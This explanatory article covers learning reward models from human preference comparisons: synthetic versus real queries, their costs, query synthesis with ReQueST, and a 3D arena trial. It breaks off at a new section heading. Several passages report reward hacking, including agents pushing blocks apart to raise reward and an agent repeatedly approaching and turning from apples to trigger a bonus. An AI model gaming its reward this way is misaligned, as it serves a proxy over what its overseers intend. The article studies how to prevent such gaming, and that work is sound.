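# Synthetic preference data or real queries: how much a reward learner saves by generating its training data

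## What does a learner save by generating preference data?

Reward learning from comparisons trains a machine towards a goal that nobody knows how to write as a formula. A person looks at two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. Given enough of these judgements, a statistical model can predict which of two new ones the person would pick, and a second system can practise until its own behaviour scores well under that model. Developers use the method to make chatbots helpful and to teach simulated robots movements that are easy to recognise but hard to specify, such as a backflip.

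Comparisons take time and money. Somebody has to make each judgement, and the behaviour has to be produced first, which may mean running a robot or driving a car. A generative model, which produces new text, images or motion resembling its training data, can supply the behaviour, the judgement or both much more cheaply. The saving is real only to the extent that the learner learns from the generated data what it would have learned from real data.

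### How a machine learns from comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method the form it usually takes with neural networks. The *items* people compared were video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The *label* was the person's answer, which could be one clip, the other, or no difference. A neural network called the *reward model* assigned a number to each moment of a clip, and the sum was the clip's score. A second network, the *agent*, controlled the robot or played the game and adjusted its behaviour to raise the score. In a repeating loop, the agent produced new clips, people compared pairs of them, and the reward model was refitted to all the answers so far.

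A trained reward model can score any amount of behaviour without further help, so people had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did. They spent three to five seconds on an average comparison and between half an hour and five hours on a whole task. The same scheme applies to a language model, where the language model is the agent and the items compared are two responses to one prompt.

To get from answers to scores, the learner needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring item A to item B depends only on the difference between their rewards, r(A) and r(B):

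P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two options have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. With a reward difference of 1, the option with the higher reward has a 73% chance, and with a difference of 3, it has a 95% chance. Adding 100 to every reward doesn't change these chances, so comparisons can reveal differences in reward but not its absolute level, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

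Training penalises the reward model more when it gave a lower probability to the answer the person chose. The loss for each comparison is −log P, where P is that probability. If the model scores A higher than B by 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B. Training adjusts the model to reduce the sum of these losses over all comparisons. An unexpected choice affects the update more, because the slope of the loss is 0.73 when the person picks B and 0.27 when they pick A.

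The assumption that people prefer the clip with the higher summed reward is convenient but somewhat wrong. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading straight for the wall but has not yet hit it, and in the other it escapes with a scrape. Summed reward favours the first clip because the scrape is penalised and the crash would happen after the clip ends, yet most people would presumably choose the second. When Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a simple grid world, a model based on how far each clip departed from the best available decisions predicted the answers better than summed reward did. This matters when reading experiments, because many save money by replacing the person with a script that compares true rewards, which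 *SPEAR* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, calls unrealistic.

A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, so picking out one reward function from 1,000 equally plausible candidates takes at least ten comparisons, however well the learner selects them. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) measures the information in a comparison as the learner's uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the learner already knew the reward function. A comparison yields a full bit only if the learner considers both answers equally likely and the person has no doubt about which to choose. Most comparisons yield less, and the yield tends to decline as the learner improves and the answers become easier to predict. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each comparison's information includes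 a factor P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the person chooses a given option. This factor is 0.25 when the rewards are equal, 0.20 when they differ by 1 and under 0.01 when they differ by 5. Learners therefore ask hundreds or thousands of questions, and the cost of asking them adds up.

### What a real query costs

The *real system* is whatever the generated data stands in for, which can be the environment that produces behaviour, the people who judge it, or both. A *real query* is one request to that system, such as driving a lap or asking a person to compare two clips. A query can require running the environment, cause damage if the run goes badly, and take up a person's time.

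*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) gives separate figures for unsafe driving during training and for the human time required. The task was Car Racing, a video game viewed from above. An agent that trained by trial and error in the game itself, using the game's true score, spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass while learning to drive well. Agents that trained from human judgements inside a learned simulator spent none there, because they did not drive in the actual game during training. They still needed a person to compare examples of driving. Each comparison took about seven seconds, and the best models needed 500 of them, or about an hour in total.

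A simulated car can drive onto the grass without doing any damage. A real car that learned this way would have to hit posts to learn to avoid them, and *UBP2* (2026) notes that collecting such experience can be impractical in high-risk settings. For a chatbot, producing two responses takes little computation and harms nobody, but the human judgement needed to compare them is scarce. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies comparisons between the best of several candidates and another item. It recommends generating more candidates for each comparison when human labels are the bottleneck, so that each label is more informative, and using the same computation to produce more comparisons when labels are easy to obtain.

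*Sample efficiency* is the performance a learner reaches for a given number of real queries, or for a given amount of whatever those queries require, such as a person's time. It therefore depends on which quantity one measures. With the learned simulator in Car Racing, the learner needed very few steps on the grass, but the simulator did not in itself make a person's answers quicker.

### What a model can supply

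A *generator* is any model that produces artificial behaviour, responses or pairs. A *synthetic pair* is a training comparison in which a model produced the items, the label or both, so the term covers some very different practices.

In the Car Racing experiment, a person compared clips of driving generated by a *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts what follows from each action. Generating behaviour this way removes the need to run the environment for each query, along with the risk of damage, but it also introduces errors about how the world works. If the simulated car grips the road better than the real one, the person may approve of a turn that would put the real car in a ditch, because they see only the simulated turn.

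When the labels are generated instead, the behaviour may be real, but an *AI judge*, a model that says which of two items is better, replaces the person. This saves human time but does not reduce the resources the environment requires. *SPEAR* adds that the vision-language models used to judge robot behaviour make mistakes and have their own cost. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the rule of thumb that human preference data is high in noise and low in bias, while synthetic preference data is the reverse. More data helps with noise but not bias. A person who clicks the wrong button one time in ten still ranks each pair correctly on average, so collecting more answers reduces the effect of the mistakes. A judge that consistently overrates one kind of answer repeats the error in every new label, and the reward model learns it as if it were part of the goal.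 Lambert cites one such bias found in practice, the tendency of language models to prefer their own responses to those of other models.

A third practice requires no human or artificial judgement when pairs are labelled. The builder makes each pair so that one item should be better than the other, usually by damaging something good. *RightDiff* (2026) trains partly on pairs of computer programs, one correct and one with a deliberately introduced bug. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) pairs a real photograph with a copy in which a model has redrawn the most eye-catching region, usually for the worse. Constructed pairs can save both the person's time and the resources used to run the environment, provided that good items already exist.

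Constructed pairs introduce doubt about whether the construction worked. The damage may be too slight to matter, so the photograph method discards pairs in which nobody would notice it. The damaged item may also contain a giveaway. The program-pair method strips out comments that mention the error, because a reward model could otherwise learn to spot comments instead of bugs. It is also hard to produce a bad item that is bad in an instructive way. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which presents a family of reasoning models, reports getting useful bad answers by giving a strong model a slightly off-topic version of the prompt, but having no success when asking strong models for subtly wrong answers. Some builders check the intended order with an AI judge. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes an earlier system, Self-Taught Evaluator, that keeps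 a judge's verdict on a constructed pair only if it matches the intended order. A mismatch could come from a bad verdict or a bad pair, and the filter can't distinguish the two.

### When generation pays for itself

Suppose a generator costs F to build and each synthetic comparison then costs s, while a real query costs q. A learner that needs n comparisons pays qn for real ones and F + sn for synthetic ones. The two bills are equal at

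n* = F / (q − s)

and beyond that number generation is cheaper. If s is as large as q, it never pays. To put figures on it, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, price a human comparison of chatbot answers at about $1.30 and a synthetic one at about one cent, so a generator with a (made-up) set-up cost of $1,000 would pay for itself after 775 comparisons.

Splitting q and s into their parts makes the formula more informative. Let E be the cost of producing two real items, including the average cost of any damage, and H the cost of a person's judgement. Let G be the cost of generating two items, J the cost of an AI judge's verdict, and C the cost of constructing a pair.

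| What the model supplies | Cost of a real query | Cost of a synthetic one | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | E + H | G + H | F / (E − G) |
| Label | E + H | E + J | F / (H − J) |
| Pair with a built-in order | E + H | C | F / (E + H − C) |

In the first row, the cost of the person's time cancels out, so a world model saves money only where real behaviour is expensive or dangerous to collect. This partly explains why work on simulated behaviour clusters around cars and robots, while AI judges are common in chatbot training. Accidents can make up most of the cost of real data. If one real clip in 200 ended in a $5,000 crash, crashes alone would add $50 to the cost of every pair.

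F includes the work of collecting data to build the simulator, which offsets part of what the learner saves per query. Kazantzidis and colleagues built theirs from 600 recorded episodes of the game, including some deliberately unsafe driving. If the recordings already exist, as they might for a company with a fleet on the road, this part of F is close to zero. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) also notes that its method, ReQueST, can use one world model for many tasks. If ten tasks share the model, each one's share of F is only a tenth.

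These calculations treat a synthetic comparison as worth as much as a real one, which is rarely true, and the relative value of the two isn't fixed. Banerjee and colleagues found that models trained on synthetic pairs made most of their gains within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off, while the best human data for chatbot answers kept improving models at much larger budgets. Beyond that point, more synthetic pairs are still cheap but barely improve the model. Whether to generate data therefore depends on its quality, which can't be judged from its price.

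### A driver who has never seen a crash

Suppose an engineer builds a world model from recordings of a careful driver on a track. The car always stays in the middle of the road, so the world model has no example of a car hitting a barrier. It may predict that the car slides along the barrier or passes through it. The people who compare the generated clips never see a realistic crash to label, so the reward model extrapolates its score for a crash without any labels to constrain it.

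*Coverage* is the extent to which the generated data includes the cases that the real system produces. Here the data covers ordinary driving very well but includes no crashes. This gap does no harm while the agent drives like the person in the recordings. Once the agent learns that cutting corners earns a higher predicted reward, it starts to pass close to the barrier, in situations that neither the world model nor the reward model was trained on. This is *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

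Real data can have the same gap. In Reddy and colleagues' Car Racing experiment, where a simulated user gave the labels, learners that saw only real runs seldom visited unsafe states, and their reward models could not reliably tell unsafe driving from good. Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend that the recordings used to build a world model include past failures, or failures staged under control, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers. The driverless-car company Waymo (2026) argues that a simulator trained only on a fleet's own road data learns from limited experience. To simulate situations its cars have never observed, it builds its simulator on a model that has already learned from a large and varied collection of videos. This widens coverage but does not ensure that the predictions are right, and there is little to check them against when no car has recorded the event.

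A shift can be less dramatic than a crash. When Kazantzidis and colleagues recoloured only the road or only the grass, their agent still drove competitively, but it drove much worse when they recoloured both, most likely because the reward model had come to identify road with grey and grass with green. A shift can also occur when the surroundings stay the same. Liu and colleagues stress that optimising an agent against a reward model changes what the agent produces, so a reward model that predicts its original comparisons well may be unreliable on the behaviour that results from this training.

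## How can a learner ask about behaviour that never happened?

In *query synthesis*, a learner generates the item it needs a person to label instead of picking one from a collection. A learner that can only show people real behaviour has to wait for a crash before it can ask about one. A learner with a generator that can depict a crash can ask and get an answer before one happens.

Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, recount how Lang and Baum tried in 1992 to teach a neural network to recognise handwritten digits by generating images and asking people to classify them. The attempt failed because the algorithm typically produced something like a blur midway between a 5 and a 7, which people classified very inconsistently. An algorithm searching for the border between two classes generates such images because it learns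 most from items close to the border, which are also the items people classify least reliably.

Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, adds that many of the images contained no recognisable character, and that researchers proposed selecting from real unlabelled examples to avoid this problem. Synthesis worked much better in another case Settles describes, where no person had to read the questions. A laboratory robot ran yeast experiments that an algorithm had designed, and the answer to each question was whether the yeast grew. The materials cost a hundredth as much as those for randomly generated experiments would have.

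### The ReQueST loop

Reddy and colleagues designed ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization", to ask people questions that are informative but still recognisable. A *trajectory* is a sequence of situations and the actions taken in them.

The learner first collects unlabelled experience in the training environment, which it did in the experiments mostly by acting at random. It then fits a generative model that assigns a probability p(τ) to any trajectory τ. p(τ) is the probability of the starting situation, multiplied at each step by the probability that the action leads to the situation that follows. For images, another network compresses each frame, in Car Racing from 12,288 numbers to 32. Searching among compressed frames keeps the results closer to plausible pictures than searching among raw pixels would.

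The learner then searches for the trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J is the *acquisition function*, a score for how useful a label on this trajectory would be. The second term measures realism and falls as the trajectory becomes less probable under the generative model. The constant λ sets how much realism counts. In a made-up example, an improbable trajectory has J = 5 and log p = −100, while a more probable one has J = 3 and log p = −20. With λ = 0.01, the improbable trajectory scores higher, at 4 against 2.8. With λ = 0.1, the more probable one scores higher, at 1 against −5.

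The user labels each step of the winning trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral. Reddy and colleagues chose these labels for simplicity and note that comparisons would also work. Each label has a fixed reward. In their navigation task, the rewards were 1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral. The reward model predicts the probability of each label and averages the rewards, weighted by those probabilities, so a step with a 50% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

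The learner retrains the reward model on all the labels so far, synthesises new trajectories with the updated model, and repeats until the user is satisfied with its predictions. An agent then acts in the real environment, using the world model to predict the results of its actions and the reward model to score them. Kazantzidis and colleagues call ReQueST the closest method to their own, and say that one difference is this continual cycle of retraining and synthesis.

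### Four reasons to ask

Ideally, J would measure how much a label would improve the final agent's performance. Nobody can compute this for a realistic task, because it depends on every trajectory the improved agent might follow, in an environment the learner may not know yet. ReQueST uses four substitutes and synthesises one trajectory for each in every round.

One substitute scores each step by how uncertain the reward model is about it. The reward model is an *ensemble* of four networks, trained on the same labels from different random starting points, and the score is the disagreement between their predictions. Suppose the only classes are safe and unsafe. If two networks give a step a 90% chance of being unsafe and the other two give it 10%, the average is 50% and the disagreement is 0.53 bits. If all four give 50%, the average is the same, but the disagreement is zero because their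 predictions are identical. This is the information measure from the previous section, with the four networks used in place of all the reward functions that are still possible.

Another substitute is to maximise predicted reward, which shows the user the behaviour that the reward model currently rates best. If that behaviour is bad, the user's label corrects an error that an agent would otherwise exploit, a failure known as *reward hacking*. A third is to minimise predicted reward, which adds examples of unsafe behaviour that an agent trying to do well would seldom produce. The fourth is to maximise novelty, measured as distance from every trajectory the user has already labelled. This helps most at the start, when the networks' disagreement is still a poor guide to what they have yet to learn.

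In Car Racing, the high-reward trajectories showed the car following the road round a bend, and the low-reward ones showed it leaving the road as fast as possible. In the uncertain ones, the car drove to the edge of the road and slowed down. In the novel ones, it stood still, since the recordings nearly always showed it moving. These trajectories also let the user inspect the reward model before an agent acts on it. If the high-reward ones show good driving and the uncertain ones puzzle the user too, it may be time to stop training the reward model.

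Reddy and colleagues removed the acquisition functions one at a time to see which mattered. Removing uncertainty hurt in digit classification, and in navigation it was the only removal that did. In Car Racing, removing the low-reward function hurt most. Novelty helped at first with digits but later did harm, because it kept producing grainy images of the same few digits. These images were far from the earlier ones according to the formula but looked much the same.

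### Tests with a built-in shift

A script with access to the true reward, rather than a person, supplied every label in these experiments, and each result averages three runs. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods that could query only real trajectories. One followed the loop of Christiano and colleagues, and the other took random actions.

In the digit test, the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment only 0 to 4. The comparison methods could query only the digits in the training environment. ReQueST could also generate queries about 0 to 4, because the researchers had trained its image generator on all ten digits. It easily outperformed the other methods, but the design had given them no way to learn the test digits.

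The navigation experiment used a square map with a goal towards the lower left and a trap towards the upper right. In training, the agent started in the lower left corner, far from the trap. In the test, it started in the upper right corner and had to get round the trap to reach the goal. ReQueST's reward model identified all the unsafe states and its agent never entered the trap, while the comparison methods' reward models identified none and their agents failed 75% of the time.

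The same test shows how a synthesised query can correct reward hacking. The learner began with a few demonstrations that moved up and to the right before reaching the goal. The reward model extrapolated from these that going further in the same direction would be even better. ReQueST's first high-reward queries therefore landed in the far corner, the simulated user labelled them neutral, and the error disappeared. The comparison methods rarely visited that corner, so their reward models retained the error.

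The set-up favoured ReQueST in several ways. Reddy and colleagues wrote the world model for this task by hand instead of learning it. They also switched off the realism term and made each query a single step from the start to any point on the map, so the learner could ask about any place directly. A real agent could move at most 0.01 units per step, so it would have needed more than 140 steps to cross from corner to corner. The gap between 100% and none shows what synthesis can do when the generator covers every relevant place and real experience does not, but it doesn't show how often a learner will be in that position.

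When Reddy and colleagues tested the digit and navigation reward models in the training environment, ReQueST did about as well as the comparison methods or worse. Labels on real behaviour were at least as useful there as labels on invented behaviour.

Car Racing was a fairer test because the starting conditions were the same in training and in use, and ReQueST had to learn its world model from recordings. It still outperformed both comparison methods, mostly because real runs seldom left the road. A generator can therefore help even when the environment stays the same, if ordinary behaviour leaves out cases that the reward model needs.

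### Realistic or informative

The best value of λ differed between tasks. With digits, an intermediate value worked best, so some loss of realism helped. In navigation, Reddy and colleagues tried only the two extremes, as a check, because they had designed the task so that ignoring realism should succeed and enforcing it should fail. In Car Racing, the strictest setting worked best. It required each frame to be the one the world model predicted from the preceding frames and actions.

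At first, people could not follow the generated driving clips, even with a heavy weight on realism. To fix this, Reddy and colleagues had to start each clip from a real recorded frame and restrict how the search could choose what happened next. They suggest that unrealistic queries are not worth using when the training and test environments are alike, because people find them hard to interpret and the situations will not come up. When the environments differ, a query that is typical of training may be irrelevant to the test.

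The formula for p(τ) helps explain why strict realism did not stop ReQueST from showing unsafe driving. It includes the probability of the starting situation and of each action's consequences, but not of the actions themselves. Steering off the road therefore does not lower p(τ), provided the car then moves as the world model predicts. This works only if those predictions are accurate. If the model was built from a careful driver's recordings and predicts that cars pass through barriers, it will score an accurate crash as unrealistic and a car passing through a barrier as realistic. A higher λ would then favour queries containing this error.

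ReQueST benefits both from having a generator and from choosing its output carefully. To separate these effects, Reddy and colleagues compared it with a method that used the same generator but picked trajectories at random. In Car Racing, ReQueST's search for informative cases led to much better driving than random actions in the simulator did. In the digit and navigation tasks, careful choice mainly made learning faster by reducing the number of labels needed, so much of the advantage over real data there probably came from being able to show the test situations at all.

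### Inventing a pair to compare

When the user compares trajectories instead of labelling steps, the learner has to invent two trajectories. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) describes the standard approach for robots. The reward is a weighted sum of known features of a trajectory, and the learner keeps a large sample of the weights that remain plausible. It then searches for the starting situation and two sequences of actions that should make the user's answer most informative about the weights. Both trajectories start from the same situation so that the user can compare them.

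An older criterion, *volume removal*, selects the question whose answer is expected to eliminate the most candidate weights. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) explains that this criterion can select two trajectories that the person finds equally good. If the two clips are identical, for example, every candidate reward function gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, so the learner is completely uncertain about the answer and learns nothing from it.

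Information gain, the measure described earlier, avoids this by subtracting the person's doubt from the learner's. For the identical clips, this is 1 bit minus 1 bit, or zero. If only two candidates remain, and one gives clip A a 95% chance while the other gives clip B 95%, the learner still can't predict the answer. But the person would have little doubt under either candidate, so the gain is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. The criterion therefore favours questions that are hard for the learner and easy for the person. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) found in simulations and a user study that the criterion produced easy questions and faster learning.

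Finding such a pair takes time, and the person has to wait. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh report that participants in an earlier study of synthesised queries complained about the speed. They instead generate a batch of questions at once, which several people can also answer in parallel. But no question in the batch can take account of the answers to the others, so the learner may ask nearly the same thing several times. To limit this repetition, their method picks questions that are both informative and unlike one another, but larger batches still tend to need more answers in total.

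Choosing questions by information gain can also waste them on details that make no difference to behaviour. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, point out that information gain treats every weight in the reward function as equally important, even one that affects only a few trajectories, and ignores where the agent will work. Their method instead chooses the question expected to bring the remaining candidate reward functions closest to agreement on a chosen measure, such as how they rank trajectories from the environment where the agent will be used.

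They tested this with simulated answers, about 95% of which matched the true reward. In one task, the learner asked about one model of robot arm feeding a patient and had to learn a reward for another model. In another, it asked about comments on a veterinary forum and had to judge writing on a philosophy forum. The new criterion beat information gain in both tasks, with gains of up to 85% across all the experiments. However, it needs examples from the setting where the reward will be used. Reddy and colleagues assumed the learner had none, which is one reason they settled for four rough substitutes.

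### How confident is the person?

How well information gain selects questions depends on its assumption about when people find a question easy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of a clear answer rises with the difference in reward, however strange the two items are. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* that people are also unsure when two items are so different that there is little basis for comparing them. Their method, Info-Synth, accounts for this uncertainty when choosing questions.

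The method represents each item as a point in a space and the person's ideal as another point, with nearer items preferred. Let D(A) and D(B) be the squared distances from the ideal to items A and B. The usual model makes the chance of choosing A depend only on D(B) − D(A). Info-Synth divides this difference by a term that grows with both distances:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), where x = (D(B) − D(A)) / (σ √(D(A)² + D(B)²))

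The constant σ sets how noisy people's answers are. With σ = 0.5, if the items' squared distances from a person's ideal are 1 and 2, the person picks the nearer item 71% of the time. At 101 and 102, the difference is the same but the figure falls to 50.3%, because both items are so far from the ideal that the person hardly cares which is closer. A plain logistic function of the difference would give 73% in both cases.

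From this model Nadagouda and colleagues work out what the best pair looks like, so the learner does not have to score a long list of candidates:

- The midpoint of the pair lies at the learner's current best estimate of the ideal, which makes the two answers equally likely.
- The two items lie on opposite sides of it, along the direction in which the learner is least certain.
- A one-dimensional search sets the distance between them. As a rough guide, each item's distance from the midpoint is the square root of the total remaining variance.

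If the learner's uncertainty has a variance of 9 in one direction and 1 in the other, each item starts about 3.2 units from the midpoint. Once answers have cut both variances to a hundredth of their original values, the distance is about 0.32, so the learner compares more similar items as it improves. Lang and Baum's method failed when it placed a single image on the border between two digits, whereas a pair can have a recognisable item on each side of the uncertain region.

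Nadagouda and colleagues used artificial items and simulated users in one of their three tests of the method. It located the ideal more accurately than an earlier synthesis method when answers were noisy, and about equally well when they were nearly noiseless. They acknowledge that the earlier method was not designed for their model of how people answer.

The second test used recorded human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, including 1,874 comparisons by one user. The learner could not use summaries it had generated itself, because nobody had judged them. Instead, it worked out the ideal pair and looked for a similar one among the recorded comparisons. This method predicted the user's preferences about as well as scoring every available pair, and took much less time.

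In the third test, the learner tuned three settings of a simulated wheeled robot, and a script marked whichever run stayed closer to the intended path as preferred. Info-Synth did best in every condition. The task suits synthesis because the learner generates only the settings and the simulator turns them into motion, so no query can show an impossible movement.

The human answers therefore came only from the test in which nobody saw a synthesised item. None of the tests measured people's confidence directly, so the claim that confidence peaks at a moderate distance remains an assumption.

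### When people replace the script

Simulated users are convenient because they answer instantly, never tire and let researchers repeat an experiment exactly. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) tested how well simulated users stand in for people. A simulated two-legged walker had to learn to stand, walk or run, and for each task it received ten rounds of feedback on 100 pairs of clips. In one condition, the label was the majority choice of 50 people. In the other, a script chose the clip with the higher true reward.

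The table gives the agents' scores as a fraction of what an agent trained directly on the true reward achieved over the same period.

| Period | Labels from | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round | People | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Script | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Up to the last round | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Script | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
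| | Script | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The first round gives the cleanest comparison, because people and the script labelled the same clips. The agents did better with human labels, although people and the script agreed on only 58% of pairs for running and 75% for walking. Metcalf and colleagues think this is because people could declare a tie. Early clips show little more than flailing, and people often had no preference. The script never recorded a tie, so it labelled even tiny differences in reward as firm preferences, and the reward model could not distinguish these from large ones.

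After the last round, the agents trained on the script's labels began to outperform those trained on people's labels. Metcalf and colleagues infer that people give less useful guidance once the behaviour is close to the target. However, agreement among the 50 people rose from poor to moderate during training, which would be surprising if the comparisons were getting harder. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which used the same reward function as the script's labels. People never saw that function, so they may have been rewarding something slightly different from what the test measured. In one example, the agent that people had taught to walk was running, with both feet off the ground.

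Keeping only the pairs on which people agree can make the reward model worse. When Metcalf and colleagues trained on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement, the score for walking was 0.56, against 0.87 for 100 pairs chosen at random. A tie among 50 people is good evidence that two clips are about equally good, and the reward model can learn from it. But when a single user must choose one clip, the same lack of preference produces an arbitrary label. Favouring confident answers, as Info-Synth does, therefore makes more sense with one user than with a crowd.

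Crowd labelling is also expensive. The study collected about 280,000 judgements to label 3,000 training pairs, so even its human labels were much cleaner than most projects could afford. Its participants watched motion from an ordinary simulator. People judged footage from a learned generator only in a later trial of ReQueST, which used paid contractors.

Whether a script or a person does the labelling matters most for the queries that ReQueST produces late in training. In navigation, its uncertain queries clustered along the edges of the goal and the trap. The script had the exact coordinates, so it could label a point just inside an edge without error. A person judging by eye whether a car at the edge of the road has left it may well give different answers at different times, as people did with the blurred digits.

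## Does this work with real people, and what does building the generator cost?

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, ran the first trial of ReQueST in which people supplied all the data. Paid contractors made the recordings for the world model and judged the clips it generated. The "real" environment was still a simulation, but a harder one than a map or a racetrack seen from above. The agent moved around a 3D arena with only a first-person view of 96 by 72 pixels, and ate apples by moving close to them. Two apples lay in the open, and a third was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. A run lasted at most 900 steps, or about 15 seconds.

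The arena came in two dangerous versions, each in three sizes. The cliff-edge version had no walls, so the agent could fall off. The other version had two red blocks on the way to the apples, and touching them counted as unsafe. The distance between the blocks set an ordinary agent's reward, so the agent could raise it by pushing the blocks apart instead of eating apples.

### From recordings to a working agent

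The contractors who made the recordings were told to explore the arena as thoroughly as they safely could. Eating apples was secondary, because the world model needed to cover the whole arena. A network trained on these recordings learned to predict future frames from past frames and a sequence of actions. Its training penalised errors many steps ahead, which helped longer clips stay coherent.

To train the reward model, a contractor watched 50-frame clips from the world model and drew a *reward sketch* for each one, a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum when it came too close to the edge or a block. Sketches carry far more information than comparisons. The first 500, drawn for clips of random actions, gave about 20,000 reward values. Rahtz and colleagues then searched for the clips that the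 resulting reward model rated highest and lowest, two of the four kinds of query in the original ReQueST, and collected 100 sketches of each.

The agent needed no further training. It used *model predictive control*, which means planning a short way ahead, acting, and planning again. Each time, it simulated 128 random sequences of 100 actions in the world model and carried out the first 50 actions of the sequence with the highest predicted reward.

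The researchers designed part of the reward by hand. An agent that maximised the sketched reward would walk up to an apple and stay there, so they added a bonus for a high predicted reward followed by a sudden drop, which happens when an apple disappears. The agent sometimes triggered the bonus by approaching an apple, turning sharply away and then looking back to do it again.

### What 170 hours bought

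The generator, a world model, required 15,000 recordings, which took 20 contractors eight hours each, or 160 person-hours. The reward model required 700 sketches, which took 10 person-hours, so the generator accounted for 94% of the human time. The researchers also say that a sketch took about 90 seconds. At that rate, 700 sketches would take 17.5 hours, and the generator would still account for 90% of the human time. Training each world model then took about two weeks on eight graphics processors.

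In the cliff-edge arena, the ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent taking random actions ate one and fell off in about half its runs. A standard reinforcement learning agent, trained on the true reward, ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training, all of them contractors' mistakes while making the recordings. Rahtz and colleagues say they had not tried very hard to prevent these mistakes.

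Because of those mistakes, the world model's training recordings included some falls. To test whether these were necessary, the researchers removed every recording that contained an unsafe event, trained a new world model and collected new sketches. The new agent was about as safe as before. It could learn to keep its distance from the edge without an accurate picture of a fall, because the contractors had walked near the edge and the sketching instructions gave the lowest score to being near it. The result therefore need not contradict the example of the careful driver whose recordings contain no crash.

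Some dangers come without such warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where a slight slip would break the cup. They suggest training the world model on dropped plastic cups and hoping that it generalises.

In the arena with the blocks, the standard agent pushed the blocks apart and barely attempted the task. Only ReQueST could do the task, although it touched the blocks more often than it had fallen off the cliff. The set-up favoured ReQueST, because its reward came from a model applied to images and moving the blocks could not directly increase that reward.

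The count of unsafe events also leaves out the runs used for tuning. A reward model's error on held-out sketches did not predict the agent's performance well, so the researchers chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the "real" environment. They acknowledge that this would not be possible in a real-world application. Until developers can choose settings without such runs, tuning will still carry some of the danger that the method removes from training.

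Performance fell gradually with less data. The agent's score stopped improving after about 250 sketches, which would take under four hours to collect at the reported rate. In a separate test, the world model's error kept falling as the number of recordings of random actions grew to 100,000. Even then, apples sometimes flickered in and out of view, and long clips could turn into a jumble of colours. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that the network's design was the main limit, and that poor footage caused most of the reward model's mistakes. If so, collecting more sketches would have helped little.

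The type of feedback mattered too. When contractors used ReQueST's original labels of good, unsafe and neutral, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the reward model had very few examples of success.

### Spreading the cost over several tasks

ReQueST can reuse a world model because the model contains no information about what people want. If one model serves k tasks like this one, each task costs

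160/k + 10 person-hours

The work takes 170 hours for one task, 90 hours per task for two, and 26 hours per task for ten. The time per task never falls below 10 hours, because each task needs that much judgement of its own.

This arithmetic assumes that the world model stays valid for each task. A model of the apple arena could probably support visiting every corner, because the recordings cover the same movements, but it could not support stacking the apples. Rahtz and colleagues did not test reuse. They trained a separate world model for each of their six arenas, even those that differed only in size.

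*Dream to Remember* (2026), a paper on robots that learn one task after another, shows that some world models can be reused for more purposes than others. It recommends one model's footage for rehearsing tasks the robot already knows, but not for learning a new task entirely in simulation. Another model followed real events closely enough for both.

Partial reuse can still save many hours. If each task after the first needs t hours of extra recordings, the average time per task over k tasks is (160 + (k − 1)t)/k + 10 hours. With t = 40, ten tasks take 62 hours each, which is more than twice the ideal 26 hours with full reuse but much less than the 170 hours with none.

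The assumption is safer when the robot and its surroundings stay the same and only the user changes. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) proposes spreading the work of building a world model across users, who share that model but each have a separate reward model. Its method, MoP-RL, also reduces the work of generating queries.

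### Using the planner's leftovers

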